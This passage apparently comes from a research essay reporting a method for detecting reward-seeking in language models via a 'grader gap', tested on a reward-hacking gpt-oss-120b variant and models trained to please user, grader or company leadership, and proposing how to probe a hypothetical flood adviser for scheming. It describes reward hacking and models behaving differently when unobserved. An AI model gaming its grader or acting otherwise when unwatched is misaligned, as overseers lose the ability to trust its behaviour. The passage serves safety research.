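Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew better. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. That version's average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned this behavior less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three more models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python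 tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care about its grader's verdict in a way its designers did not intend, but it doesn't show why the model cares. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both valuing the verdict for its own sake and seeking it to protect another goal, so a schemer could have a large grader gap. The o3 run also wasn't a test of MONA, and none of the tasks involved an outcome decades away.

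To adapt the method to the flood adviser, researchers could teach one copy that the engineers favour the marsh but such marshes usually fail, and a second copy that the engineers favour the wall but such walls usually fail. An adviser that wants approval would follow the engineers, while one that wants a dry town would tend to avoid the option that usually fails. A scheming adviser might follow the engineers too, so the researchers would also need to test what each copy does when it believes nobody will ever rate its choice.
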